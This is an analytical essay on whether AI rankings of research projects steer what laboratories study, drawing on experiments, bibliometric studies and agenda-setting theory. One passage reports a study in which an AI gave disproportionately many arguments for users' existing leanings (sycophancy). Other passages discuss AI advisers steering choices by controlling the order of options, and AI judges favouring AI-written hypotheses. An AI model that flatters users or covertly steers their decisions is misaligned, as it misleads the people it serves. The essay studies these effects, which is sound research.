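To measure how far researchers follow AI suggestions, we need to know how stable their judgments are without advice. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh came from a recent paper in the researcher's field and was the same on both occasions, though the researchers did not know it would be repeated. They gave 7,938 ratings in total.

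The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). So, despite the paper's title, it is not clear that researchers as a group became more generous. The stronger finding is that individuals were inconsistent. A researcher's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before one could safely conclude that their opinion had changed.

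This much noise could easily reorder a list. Zhang and colleagues put the typical error in a single rating at about 1.6 points. Suppose a researcher's underlying opinion of project A is one point higher than their opinion of project B, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Then B gets the higher rating about 33% of the time. If the researcher rates both projects again a month later, their order will change about 44% of the time (2 × 0.33 × 0.67).

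Because researchers' rankings can change even without advice, an experiment that compares rankings before and after AI advice would count many changes the advice did not cause. The simplest remedy is a control group that ranks the projects twice without advice. This inconsistency also means that a laboratory often has no settled order for AI advice to change. When two projects are close, even weak advice may determine which comes first, and the staff may not feel that it changed their minds.

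Zhang and colleagues show how the lack of a control can mislead. They adjusted their AI system to match the researchers' first ratings and had it select new ideas for the second session. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. But the repeated idea, though unchanged, also scored 0.44 points higher than before, and once they allowed for this, the apparent improvement disappeared.

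### AI feedback on 31,000 preprints

The best evidence on what researchers do, as opposed to what they say, is a 2024 field experiment. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 31,020 new arXiv preprints into two groups. For about half of the preprints, they emailed the authors a private link to AI feedback on the paper, including reviewer-style comments, alternative titles and grammar corrections. They did not contact the other authors.

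Papers in the feedback group had 12.55% more revisions over the next month. But authors rarely revise a preprint in any given month, so the increase was only from roughly 4 to 4.5 revisions per 100 papers, or about 78 extra revisions across the group's 15,542 papers.

Many authors probably never opened the link, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. The control group received no message, so the email might also have worked partly by reminding authors that the paper existed. Wang and colleagues think the content mattered, because authors in the feedback group made somewhat more substantive changes than the control group but about as many changes to language and formatting, though they describe this comparison as exploratory.

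Among authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI use, a single unsolicited email of feedback also seems to have slightly increased the use of AI in their papers over the next year, an effect that may matter more in the long run. A detection program estimated that AI had written 15.0% of the text in their abstracts, compared with 14.2% for the control group. Such programs make mistakes, but random assignment should spread them evenly between the groups. Low uptake of one piece of advice therefore does not imply low uptake of all later advice.

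The feedback arrived after the authors had chosen the project, done the research and written the paper, so it shows that AI advice can change a project at the end, when the easiest response is to edit a file. Moving a two-year project to the top of the list is a much bigger step. On the other hand, a laboratory that asks for a ranking wants the advice, which these authors had not requested.

### Whether experience makes researchers harder to influence

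Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant effect on revisions only among less established researchers. Revisions rose by about 19% for papers whose authors were at an earlier career stage and by about 20% for those whose authors had a lower h-index, a measure of how much their work is cited. They also rose by about 20% for papers where no contacted author worked in a country with English as an official language. This does not quite prove that the groups differ, because an effect can be significant in one group and narrowly miss significance in another. But it is consistent with the reluctance of senior scientists in the study of AI hypotheses.

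If the pattern is real, AI advice on what to study first would most affect people early in their careers. They control less money than senior scientists, but they have more years ahead for an early choice to affect their skills and later projects. The Dutch study of early grants found that narrowly winning one made a difference for at least eight years.

Experience may protect people less when they don't notice the influence. A column in The Transmitter gives examples from other professions. When German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, the roll influenced the sentence they gave. Among 50 professional readers of mammograms, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. These experts had not knowingly decided to rely on the dice or the computer.

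A recommendation can also change how good something looks. *AI Can Enhance Creativity in Social Networks* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated others' ideas for novelty while an AI system recommended whom to follow. Everyone saw the same ideas, but they rated an idea as slightly more novel when the system had recommended the person behind it. The participants were not choosing research projects, but a ranking might have a similar influence on a senior scientist who thinks of it as just one opinion.

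### Experiments on decisions outside research

Experiments on money and other everyday decisions are only indirect evidence about researchers, who know more about their projects than most people know about pensions. But unlike the studies of researchers, some of these experiments randomise the content of the advice.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants chose a portfolio, saw one of two AI recommendations at random and could then revise their choice. The recommendations came from two AI models given the same information, and one was fairly aggressive while the other was conservative.

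Every participant made the final choice, yet about 37% of the difference between the recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. Most participants (81%) revised their choice, and those who did moved about halfway towards the advice. A short explanation of the reasoning made no detectable difference. The recommendation changed how much risk people took, but Choi and colleagues detected no change in their return relative to that risk.

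People can move halfway towards advice about a pension, but a researcher can put only one project first. Suppose an AI system rates project A at 5 out of 10 and project B at 8. A researcher who had rated them 7 and 6 moves halfway towards the AI's ratings, to 6 and 7, and now starts with B. A second researcher, who had rated them 9 and 4, also moves halfway, to 7 and 6, but still starts with A. Both gave the advice the same weight, but it changed only the first researcher's order. Researchers are therefore likely to follow advice on order mainly when the decision is close.

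People often tell an AI system what they prefer, and the system may agree with them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without first chatting with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, chatting brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, most of whom had expected chatting to move them further apart.

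Conlon and Schwardmann think that people allowed for the flattery and learned from the facts. When the AI was instructed to flatter people more, their views converged less, but still ended up no further apart than those of people who had no chat. Laboratory staff who tell an AI system that they favour project A may therefore hear mostly arguments for A and still become less attached to it, so the system's agreeable tone would be a poor guide to its influence.

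The most recent of these experiments found no clear effect on behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some had no advice. The three groups offered averages of £25.80, £28.30 and £30.40 respectively, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet participants rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Laboratories' statements that they trust an AI system's rankings are therefore weak evidence that they act on them.

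The advice may still have had an effect despite this result. The evidence against a difference between AI advice and no advice was weak, and an average can stay the same while some people give more and others give less. The AI's advice was also not very distinctive. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how much it would donate, it chose the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90, apparently because it adapted to the person it was talking to.

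A ranking of research projects is probably more like the pension advice, because it is specific and doesn't change in response to the user. But if the staff discuss the list with the AI system before it ranks anything, it may be more like the donations case. Whether researchers follow the advice could therefore depend as much on how the laboratory asks for it as on how good it is.

### What an experiment on order would need

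No known study has randomised the order of research projects. The closest experiments with scientists concern hypotheses they might pursue one day or papers they had already written. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) have registered a 24-month trial of an AI tool for academics. They plan to measure outcomes such as papers, co-authors and job satisfaction. The trial could show that academics publish more with AI, but a count of papers would not show whether they took up their projects in a different order.

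A direct test would be fairly simple. Each laboratory would write down its own order, then receive an AI ranking that randomly put project A or project B first. The experimenters would record which of the two the laboratory started with. They would not need to give anyone bad advice, because some of a model's choices depend on which option is shown first, as in Trehan and Chopra's test. In those cases, randomising the order of the options would be enough to randomise the recommendation.

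The number of laboratories needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose every laboratory starts with either A or B, and half would choose A without advice. If the recommendation shifted first choices by 37 percentage points, as much as the pension advice shifted portfolios, about 50 laboratories would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the shift were only 10 points, the experiment would need almost 800. A third group with no AI ranking would show how often laboratories depart from their own written order without one. The experimenters could measure uptake within months but would have to follow the laboratories for many years to learn whether the end states differed.

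## Which directions AI systems favour and whether they agree

A bad ranking may make one laboratory start with the wrong project without much affecting its field, as long as other laboratories' advisers make different mistakes. Suppose 100 laboratories must each start with project A or project B, which are equally promising, and each follows an adviser who is equally likely to recommend either. If the advisers choose independently, an average of 50 laboratories start with A, and the number is between 40 and 60 in 96% of cases. If all 100 consult one AI system that gives everyone the same answer, the average is still 50, but every laboratory starts with the same project and the other gets no attention at first.

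*Correlated advice* means similar recommendations given to many researchers because they consult the same or similar AI systems. It usually falls between these extremes. If any two laboratories' choices have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number that start with A is

5 × √(1 + 99ρ)

This is 5 if the correlation ρ is 0, 16.5 if it is 0.1, and 50 if it is 1, so even slightly similar advice can make a field much more lopsided.

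Correlation matters most for projects that advisers tend to rank low. In the earlier example of 50 laboratories and a neglected project, the chance that at least one took it up was 92% if they decided independently, but could be close to 5% if they all used one AI system. If ten laboratories followed each of five independent systems, the chance would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The chance therefore depends on how many systems researchers use and whether those systems make different mistakes.

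### Whether different models make the same mistakes

AI advisers may agree because they are all right, so the clearest evidence of shared errors comes from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, roughly twice the baseline rate or more. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so better models will not necessarily give more varied advice.

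Following the majority answer of several models can therefore be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

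Forecasting is closer to judging research projects, because nobody knows the answer in advance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o and to versions of Claude and Gemini, and the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. When n equally accurate advisers have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging those of

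n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. For the three models this comes to about 1.2. Three human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2, which is typical according to earlier research, would be worth about 2.1. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.77, or 1.3.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figure also comes from different questions. Research rankings have no answer key, so we can't tell whether their errors are equally similar. But a laboratory that checks one model's ranking against those of two other models should not treat their agreement as three independent opinions.

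### What AI systems propose

Most evidence on the directions AI systems favour concerns ideas they generate themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about their advice on the order of research. A system that keeps proposing familiar topics might still rank an unfamiliar one first if people included it in the list of options.

Tang and Yang collected 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 155 research areas, from medicine to sociology. They combined five language models with five agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by making it criticise its own drafts. Each run started from five published papers. They then used another model to represent every idea and paper as a point in a space where texts on similar subjects lie close together.

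| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were less varied than human papers in every field except mathematics, although every framework asked for novelty and one told its agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Only 10.5% of the ideas posed a question that the starting papers did not, while 90.4% introduced a new method. Using several models added only a little variety. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, still closer than two human papers.

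The second comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because its human papers were chosen for citing at least one of the starting papers, and people often cite a paper in passing while working on something else. This objection applies less to the other two comparisons, though the third also uses papers that cite the starting ones.

Four of the five models were fairly small and free for anyone to download. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was stronger, but its ideas were even less varied (0.518, versus 0.585 for the matching human papers) and stayed closer to the starting papers. Its ideas resembled papers cited about as often as later human work, while the other models' ideas resembled less-cited papers. A stronger model's ideas may therefore cover better topics within a narrower range, though one model is little evidence of a trend.

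Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses from 19 ordinary chat models with those from seven reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The chat models' hypotheses clustered together, but the reasoning models' were about as diverse as the human authors'. The number of parameters in each model did not fully explain the difference.

Reasoning models can still agree with one another. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 12 models from four companies, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, each propose ten new hypotheses for each of 102 recent papers. On a scale where 1 means identical, two hypotheses about the same materials science paper had an average similarity of 0.72 if they came from one model and 0.64 if they came from different companies' models. Hypotheses about different papers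 averaged 0.39.

Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct hypotheses each set of ten contained. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, compared with 3.6 when each of ten models supplied one. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. The researchers did not ask ten scientists to read the same papers, so we don't know whether people's hypotheses would have been more varied.

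These results are compatible with those of Bao and colleagues, who measured how widely hypotheses spread from the puzzles that prompted them. Ten models could each range widely from one puzzle to the next and still give similar answers to the same puzzle. Many of the models Bisht and colleagues used were also set to reason only briefly. When many laboratories ask the same question, the relevant measure is how similar the answers are.

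When scientists proposed that an effect their colleagues expected does not exist, even the varied models usually proposed nothing of the kind. Such proposals appeared in only 0.8% of the papers that Bao and colleagues studied, and in 90.6% of those cases none of the models made one. Researchers who took all their ideas from such models might leave some widely held assumptions untested.

How different AI and human research look also depends on how finely we describe them. According to *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents reached the broad directions that a research community went on to pursue, but their proposals matched almost none of the approaches that humans took. Comparing only the directions would therefore show little difference, and any steering here would show up mainly in a fine description of the end state.

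Advice becomes more varied when each laboratory tells the system about its own work. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) generated a research direction for each of 24 researchers from information about them, and 22 were distinct. The repeats came from two pairs of researchers, who all received directions about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis, a highly cited theme. In a field with thousands of researchers, even this rate of repetition could send many people to the same few topics.

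### Whether AI judges share preferences

Bao and colleagues also used models to judge hypotheses, a task closer to advising on the order of research, and the models favoured AI-generated hypotheses. On a scale from 1 to 9, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI-generated hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the human authors' hypotheses 6.20. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 6.67 and 4.36. This fits the earlier finding that two AI reviewers scored AI-written research plans about one point higher than human-written ones. If a laboratory's list mixes projects from both sources, several AI advisers may all move the AI-written ones towards the top.

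The models also gave nearly everything a fairly high score, whereas experts gave weak ideas low scores. When scores are this close together, a slight preference that several models share can decide the order. Asking the models to compare two hypotheses directly, as tournament systems do, avoids bunched scores. But the models picked the one the expert preferred only 53% to 61% of the time, and a logically equivalent rewording of the question could change their choice.

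Human judges are not very consistent either. In a separate set of conference reviews, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. But different reviewers' mistakes may partly cancel out, while copies of one model all have the same preferences. These judging models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate without being more varied.

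### Published papers and grant proposals

What researchers study would be better evidence than what AI systems suggest, but the effect of advice is difficult to isolate. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 (about 0.75%) that used AI. They measured the breadth of a batch of papers by the distance from its centre to its most distant paper. By this measure, batches of AI papers were 4.63% narrower than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

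Hao and colleagues describe this as AI narrowing the range of topics that scientists study, but they compared AI papers and other papers, not science with AI and science without it. Scientists who already worked on narrow, data-rich topics may have been more likely to use AI, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. AI papers were also a small share of the total, so they could have covered a narrower range of topics without noticeably narrowing science as a whole.

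The study also covers AI tools of every kind. Support vector machines and principal component analysis were among the most common, and these older methods classify or summarise data but don't recommend projects. The 4.63% figure therefore doesn't measure what happens when researchers ask AI systems what to study. It does show that using a helpful tool can coincide with a narrower choice of topics, even if nobody uses the tool for advice.

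Grant proposals are closer to the point at which researchers choose their projects. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed confidential proposals from two large US universities to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), along with all public awards from the two agencies. They estimated from the wording how much of each abstract a language model had written or changed, then measured how much the project differed from those the agency had funded the year before.

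Proposals with more AI involvement were more like recently funded work. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement lowered an award's rank for distinctiveness by about 5 percentile points at the NSF and 4 at the NIH. The comparison was between projects by the same investigator, so the drop does not just reflect which scientists use AI. It also doesn't seem to be just a matter of style, because measured distinctiveness hardly changed when Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021.

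At the NIH, proposals with high AI involvement were also about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding. The resulting grants produced about 5% more papers, but no detectable increase in highly cited ones. Qian and colleagues found neither pattern at the NSF. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What Cost?* (2026) reports that the contrast remained when the team looked only at biomedical research, so differences in the subjects the agencies fund don't fully explain it. Qian suggests in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* that NIH reviewers may give more credit to incremental projects that are sure to produce papers, but calls this speculation.

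These are correlations, and investigators might use AI more for routine proposals than for ambitious ones. They may also have used AI only for the writing, after choosing the project. Even so, the NIH result shows how a small shared tendency could grow. If AI moves proposals closer to past awards and reviewers prefer those proposals, next year's awards will include more such projects for later applicants to imitate.

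### How AlphaFold widened protein research

AI can also lead scientists to less familiar subjects. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Working out a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 researchers suddenly got free access to hundreds of thousands of predictions.

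Only about 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins that Hill and Stein considered already had an experimental structure. AlphaFold's predictions added little for these proteins but a lot for the others. Before 2021, research on the two groups had been growing at similar rates. Afterwards, basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on those with one, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. By then, papers about proteins without a known structure were also about 50% more likely than papers about the other group to cite AlphaFold, which makes it harder to attribute the shift to something else that happened in 2021.

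The shift was substantial, but it left most of the inequality in place. Proteins with known structures had started with roughly 9 to 18 times as many papers each as those without. If the ratio was 10 to 1, a relative rise of 40% for the proteins without known structures would reduce it to about 7 to 1. Hill and Stein also found no sign that early drug research had moved towards the newly predicted proteins, though that estimate is imprecise and such work may come later.

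Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar change among scientists who determine protein structures. The share of their work on new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold2 came out. The change occurred mainly where AlphaFold2 made high-confidence predictions. In papers that used structural information, the share of work on understudied human genes rose by 29% from its 2020 level. Scientists had neglected many such genes for decades, as an earlier section described.

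To explain why some tools widen research and others narrow it, Sun and colleagues compare how much a tool improves the chance of success on familiar and unfamiliar projects. Suppose a laboratory can study either a familiar protein, with a 50% chance of a result worth 100, or a new one, with a 10% chance of a result worth 300, at the same cost. The expected values are 50 and 30, so the laboratory chooses the familiar protein. A tool that raises the chances to 75% and 12% makes the values 75 and 36, which strengthens the case for the familiar protein. A tool that instead raises the chances to 55% and 30% makes the values 55 and 90, so the laboratory switches to the new one.

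AlphaFold seems to have been the second kind of tool, because it provided the most new information about proteins that researchers knew least about. It also shows that laboratories can share an AI system without all working in the same direction. Thousands of laboratories used the same predictions, but each could look up its own protein, and AlphaFold did not rank the proteins. A system that gives every laboratory the same top ten could lead them all in the same direction.

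### Where shared preferences come from

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that developers of different language models use overlapping collections of web text, similar designs and similar training methods. Models also learn science mainly from published papers, which include more successes than failures, so a model may recommend a method that several laboratories have already tried and quietly given up. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model that learned from unpublished failed attempts to make a type of crystal chose better conditions for new attempts than experienced chemists did.

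Developers adjust a model so that people prefer its answers, which tends to make those answers more conventional. Bisht and colleagues worry about the effect on research into solid battery materials, where a few well-known families dominate the literature. A laboratory that asked several models which material to make next might get similar suggestions from all of them. Bisht and colleagues did not test this prediction.

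AI systems also tend to favour goals that are easy to measure. Software can predict how well a battery material conducts ions, but it is much harder to predict whether a factory could make the material cheaply or recycle it. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI disproportionately on topics with plenty of data. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to AI use.

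Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can reinforce this pattern. Spelda and Stritecky argue in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* (2026) that scientists influence which areas AI improves in by choosing what to put in public benchmarks. If chemists supply many good problems and ecologists few, developers may make models more useful for chemistry than for ecology. Checking that each problem is valid won't prevent this, because the chemistry problems could all be valid. Spelda and Stritecky therefore recommend benchmarks on which a model's score is hard to predict from its scores on existing ones.

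The wording of a request can matter as much as any of the factors above. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes an AI agent that proposed research questions, picked one and carried out the study. Fujimura revised the agent's instructions over 13 development runs. When the instructions named "future autonomous research agents" as the readers, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed mostly questions about language models and research practice, 16 of 19 in one run and 15 of 18 in the next. After Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of another model's 15 questions were about such problems, up from none in the previous run.

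Some influences were accidental. In one run, 7 of 15 questions were about compression, storage and similar subjects, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage and computing time. In two successive runs with nearly the same instructions about what to study, the same model produced seven matching pairs of questions, although neither run had access to the other. When the model was switched and the instructions kept nearly the same, the country and subject of the questions changed, but they were still about societal problems.

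Fujimura often changed other parts of the instructions at the same time, and sometimes the model, so these runs can't show how much each sentence mattered. They do suggest that laboratories using different models could get similar advice if they copied the same instructions. Laboratories using the same model might get more varied advice if each wrote its own instructions.

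## How much influence remains when people make the final choice

Staff can ignore an AI system's ranking. Premise 4 of the argument for neutrality is that any remaining effect is theirs, because people make the final choice. The pension experiment counts against this premise, because AI advice changed how much risk people took even though they all made the final decision. An adviser that sets the order of questions can also sometimes change the outcome without changing anyone's mind about any of those questions.

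### Free judgements that depend on the order

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) explains how this can happen. A person or group considers several propositions one at a time. Their initial verdict on each is the one they would give if they considered it alone. They follow that verdict unless it contradicts what they have already accepted, in which case the earlier decisions override it. The rule suits cases where reversing a decision is expensive or would damage credibility, as is often true for a laboratory that has bought equipment and hired staff.

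Suppose the head of a laboratory finds each of these propositions reasonable on its own:

- We should start the eye-cell project this year.
- We should start the gene project this year.
- We should hire nobody this year.

The present staff can run only one project, so the head can accept any two of the propositions but not all three. If the questions come in the order above, the head approves both projects and then has to hire. If the order is eye cells, hiring, genes, the head turns down the gene project. If it is genes, hiring, eye cells, the head turns down the eye-cell project. The last proposition fails each time, so an AI system that arranged the questions would determine which proposition failed, although the head judged each freely and the system gave no opinion on any of them.

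A head who compared all three propositions at the start could avoid this. List proves that different orders can lead to contradictory decisions if and only if the initial verdicts can't all be true. Order makes no difference to people whose views are consistent and who accept everything that follows from them. The conflict is easy to spot among three propositions, but among ten projects that share staff, machines and a budget, it may not appear until the money has been spent.

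Groups have a harder problem, because they can be inconsistent even if every member is consistent. Suppose a committee of three runs the laboratory. Member 1 wants both projects and is willing to hire. Member 2 wants the eye-cell project and no hiring, and member 3 wants the gene project and no hiring. Every member's plan is coherent, but all three propositions have a two-to-one majority. The committee is in the same position as the head, and again the last proposition fails.

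A 2002 working paper of the same title gives a more striking example. A government's three members all oppose a tax rise, but two of the three favour each of three spending increases, on education, health and defence. All agree that making all three increases would require higher taxes. If the government considers taxes first, it rejects the rise and later has to refuse one of the spending increases. If it considers taxes last, it has to adopt a tax rise that every member opposed.

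List proves that the order will matter for some combinations of views if a group gives its members equal weight, lets them hold any consistent views and insists on a verdict on every proposition. A group can avoid this by requiring more than a two-thirds majority. In the laboratory example, fewer than a third of the members would then oppose each accepted proposition. If the committee accepted all three, at least one member would support all three, which no consistent member does. But the committee would be deadlocked, since none of the propositions has that much support. Letting one person decide also avoids the problem. The order also stops mattering if the members can be lined up, say from cautious to bold, so that the supporters of each proposition are all at one end. The majority then agrees with the middle member on every proposition.

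The order can also affect how people vote. If member 3 cares most about not hiring and knows that hiring comes last, they have a reason to vote against the gene project despite supporting it. If they do, the committee starts only the eye-cell project and hires nobody. So publishing the agenda can change the outcome before anyone discusses the final item.

Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, apply the model to one person's choice between two options. They suggest that wording affects the choice when it changes the order in which people think about the relevant considerations, and that order changes their decision. In one of their examples, 65% of people asked to pick between two candidates for an engineering job chose the one with better technical knowledge. Other participants filled in a missing score to make the two candidates equally good, and their answers implied that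 only 34% would have preferred the technical candidate. A laboratory's staff might therefore rank projects differently depending on whether an AI system asked them to compare projects in pairs or score them one attribute at a time.

### What an agenda-setter can achieve

Voting theory has stronger results about the power of someone who controls an agenda. Suppose the committee compares projects two at a time, keeping the winner of each vote to face the next project. Its members rank four projects as follows, from best to worst:

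- Member 1: C, D, B, A
- Member 2: A, C, D, B
- Member 3: B, A, C, D

If C faces A first, A wins with the votes of members 2 and 3. Then B beats A, and finally D beats B. The committee chooses D, although all three members prefer C to D. Nobody lies or makes a mistake in any vote, but the chair never puts D against C.

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) shows how far this can go when voters choose among proposals that differ in at least two respects, such as cost and risk. Unless one proposal can beat or tie with every other, which is rare, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any proposal to almost any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to a much wider range of preferences. The outcome can be worse for everybody, as in the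 example.

The theorem needs conditions that real committees often fail to meet. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list five in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The agenda-setter must know everyone's preferences. Voters must be willing to vote for a proposal they only barely prefer, and they must vote sincerely at each step instead of looking ahead. The existing plan must enter the voting at the start, not the end. There must be no limit on how many proposals the agenda-setter introduces or how much they differ.

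Even if all five hold, moving a group away from the centre of its members' views can take impractically many votes that jump back and forth between extremes. Feld and colleagues measure this difficulty with the *yolk*. If each voter's favourite proposal is a point on a map, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the points on either side. When the yolk is small, opinions are close to having a clear middle, and the agenda-setter can do little. Researchers who broadly agree about what makes a good project are therefore hard to steer away from that middle by this method.

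If the existing plan comes last, the agenda-setter has less power. The best they can do is make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of whichever proposal they like most among those that would beat the existing plan. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of power in 1978. The agenda-setter has more of it when the existing plan is worse for the committee's middle member. Suppose that member wants to spend 50% of the laboratory's time on new methods, and the figure will stay at 20% if the committee rejects the proposal. The member prefers anything between 20% and 80% to staying at 20%, so an agenda-setter who wants as much as possible can get almost 80%. If the existing figure were 40%, the agenda-setter could get only about 60%.

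This works on one person as well as on a committee, so it is more relevant to AI advice than McKelvey's theorem. An AI system that offers a single complete research plan to staff who have no plan of their own could strongly influence their choice. It has much less influence over staff who see the whole ranked list and can pick the fourth project as easily as the first.

In a column for Bocconi University about his research on AI assistants, Martino Banchio writes that the user keeps the final decision, but the assistant controls which options to show and in what order. Its power is limited because it doesn't fully know what the user wants. A waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish will persuade some customers and lose the rest. Laboratory staff who discuss their plans at length with an AI system reduce this limit, because they tell it much of what it would need to know to steer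 their choices.

### Judging which ideas merit pursuit

All this concerns how an order affects a choice. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi asks where AI systems get the order from. Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, discusses systems that predict discoveries or recommend ideas, and distinguishes five effects they could have:

- *Acceleration*: people make the same worthwhile discoveries sooner.
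- *Expansion*: they make worthwhile discoveries they would otherwise have missed.
- *Misdirection*: they pursue something not worth pursuing, which they would have left alone.
- *Foreclosure*: they fail to pursue something worthwhile that they would have pursued.
- *Prevention*: they avoid something not worth pursuing that they would have pursued.

Of the five effects, only acceleration leaves the final results of the research unchanged. The other four steer the research, and two of them are good. Prevention and foreclosure are hard to tell apart in practice, because in both cases the evidence is a project that nobody did.

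Khosrowi objects that developers move too easily from prediction to recommendation. One system he describes learned from over a hundred research group leaders, who rated how interesting they found 4,400 AI-generated ideas. It can predict what such people will find interesting, which is useful but doesn't establish what is worth doing. A system that learns from published papers has a similar problem. It may correctly predict that scientists will connect two ideas because the topic is well funded or the right people know each other. Neither is a good reason to recommend the connection. Nor is an idea worth pursuing just because nobody would otherwise pursue it.

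Accuracy is also hard to interpret once people follow the predictions. Suppose a system predicts that 100 topics will be popular in five years, and 60 of them would have become popular anyway. If researchers read the list and take up another 30, the system will appear 90% accurate. Greater influence on researchers would therefore make it look more accurate. Developers usually avoid this problem by testing systems on past research, which the predictions couldn't have affected, but these tests don't measure what happens when researchers start using the system.

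Khosrowi thinks it is harder than it sounds to solve this by having people set the goals and the system rank projects by them. Researchers often work out what they value as a project goes along, as when work on machine learning led to new questions about fairness. The rankings may also contain values that nobody chose, and competition for papers and grants gives people a reason not to examine the rankings closely.

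### A named researcher for every question

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) propose a practical rule for keeping people in charge. AI systems may suggest questions, but a named researcher should be responsible for each question a team pursues. That researcher must endorse the question for reasons they can state, and must have real authority to reject the system's proposals.

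The rule has a sensible motive, since a requirement to choose freely could not be enforced. Nobody can observe whether a researcher really chose a question that an AI system had ranked first, but colleagues can check whether the researcher can defend it. Heidari and Mohseni would use existing tests for this: examinations, grant panels and talks.

In the paper's disclosure of AI use, Heidari writes that the decision to ground the paper in a single principle was hers, and that Claude, the AI model she used for feedback, had recommended doing so. The paper's rule allows this because she made the decision, can defend it and answers for it. But neither the rule nor the disclosure settles whether the paper would have had the same structure without the recommendation.

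The rule therefore improves accountability more than it reduces steering. In the laboratory example, every committee member could give honest reasons for every vote, and the order of the questions still determined the result. Having to state reasons may discourage people from approving a ranking without reading it, which would lower uptake, but an AI system can supply good reasons for whatever it ranked first. The rule would reduce steering more if the named researcher also had to explain why the team did not start with the project ranked second, because that would require comparing the two.

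### Whether human advisers do the same

Defenders of AI advice can fairly reply that somebody has always set the order of research. Supervisors tell students what to study first, funders publish priorities, and search engines rank papers. None of these is neutral, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people affected. A laboratory that stopped using AI would go back to these influences.

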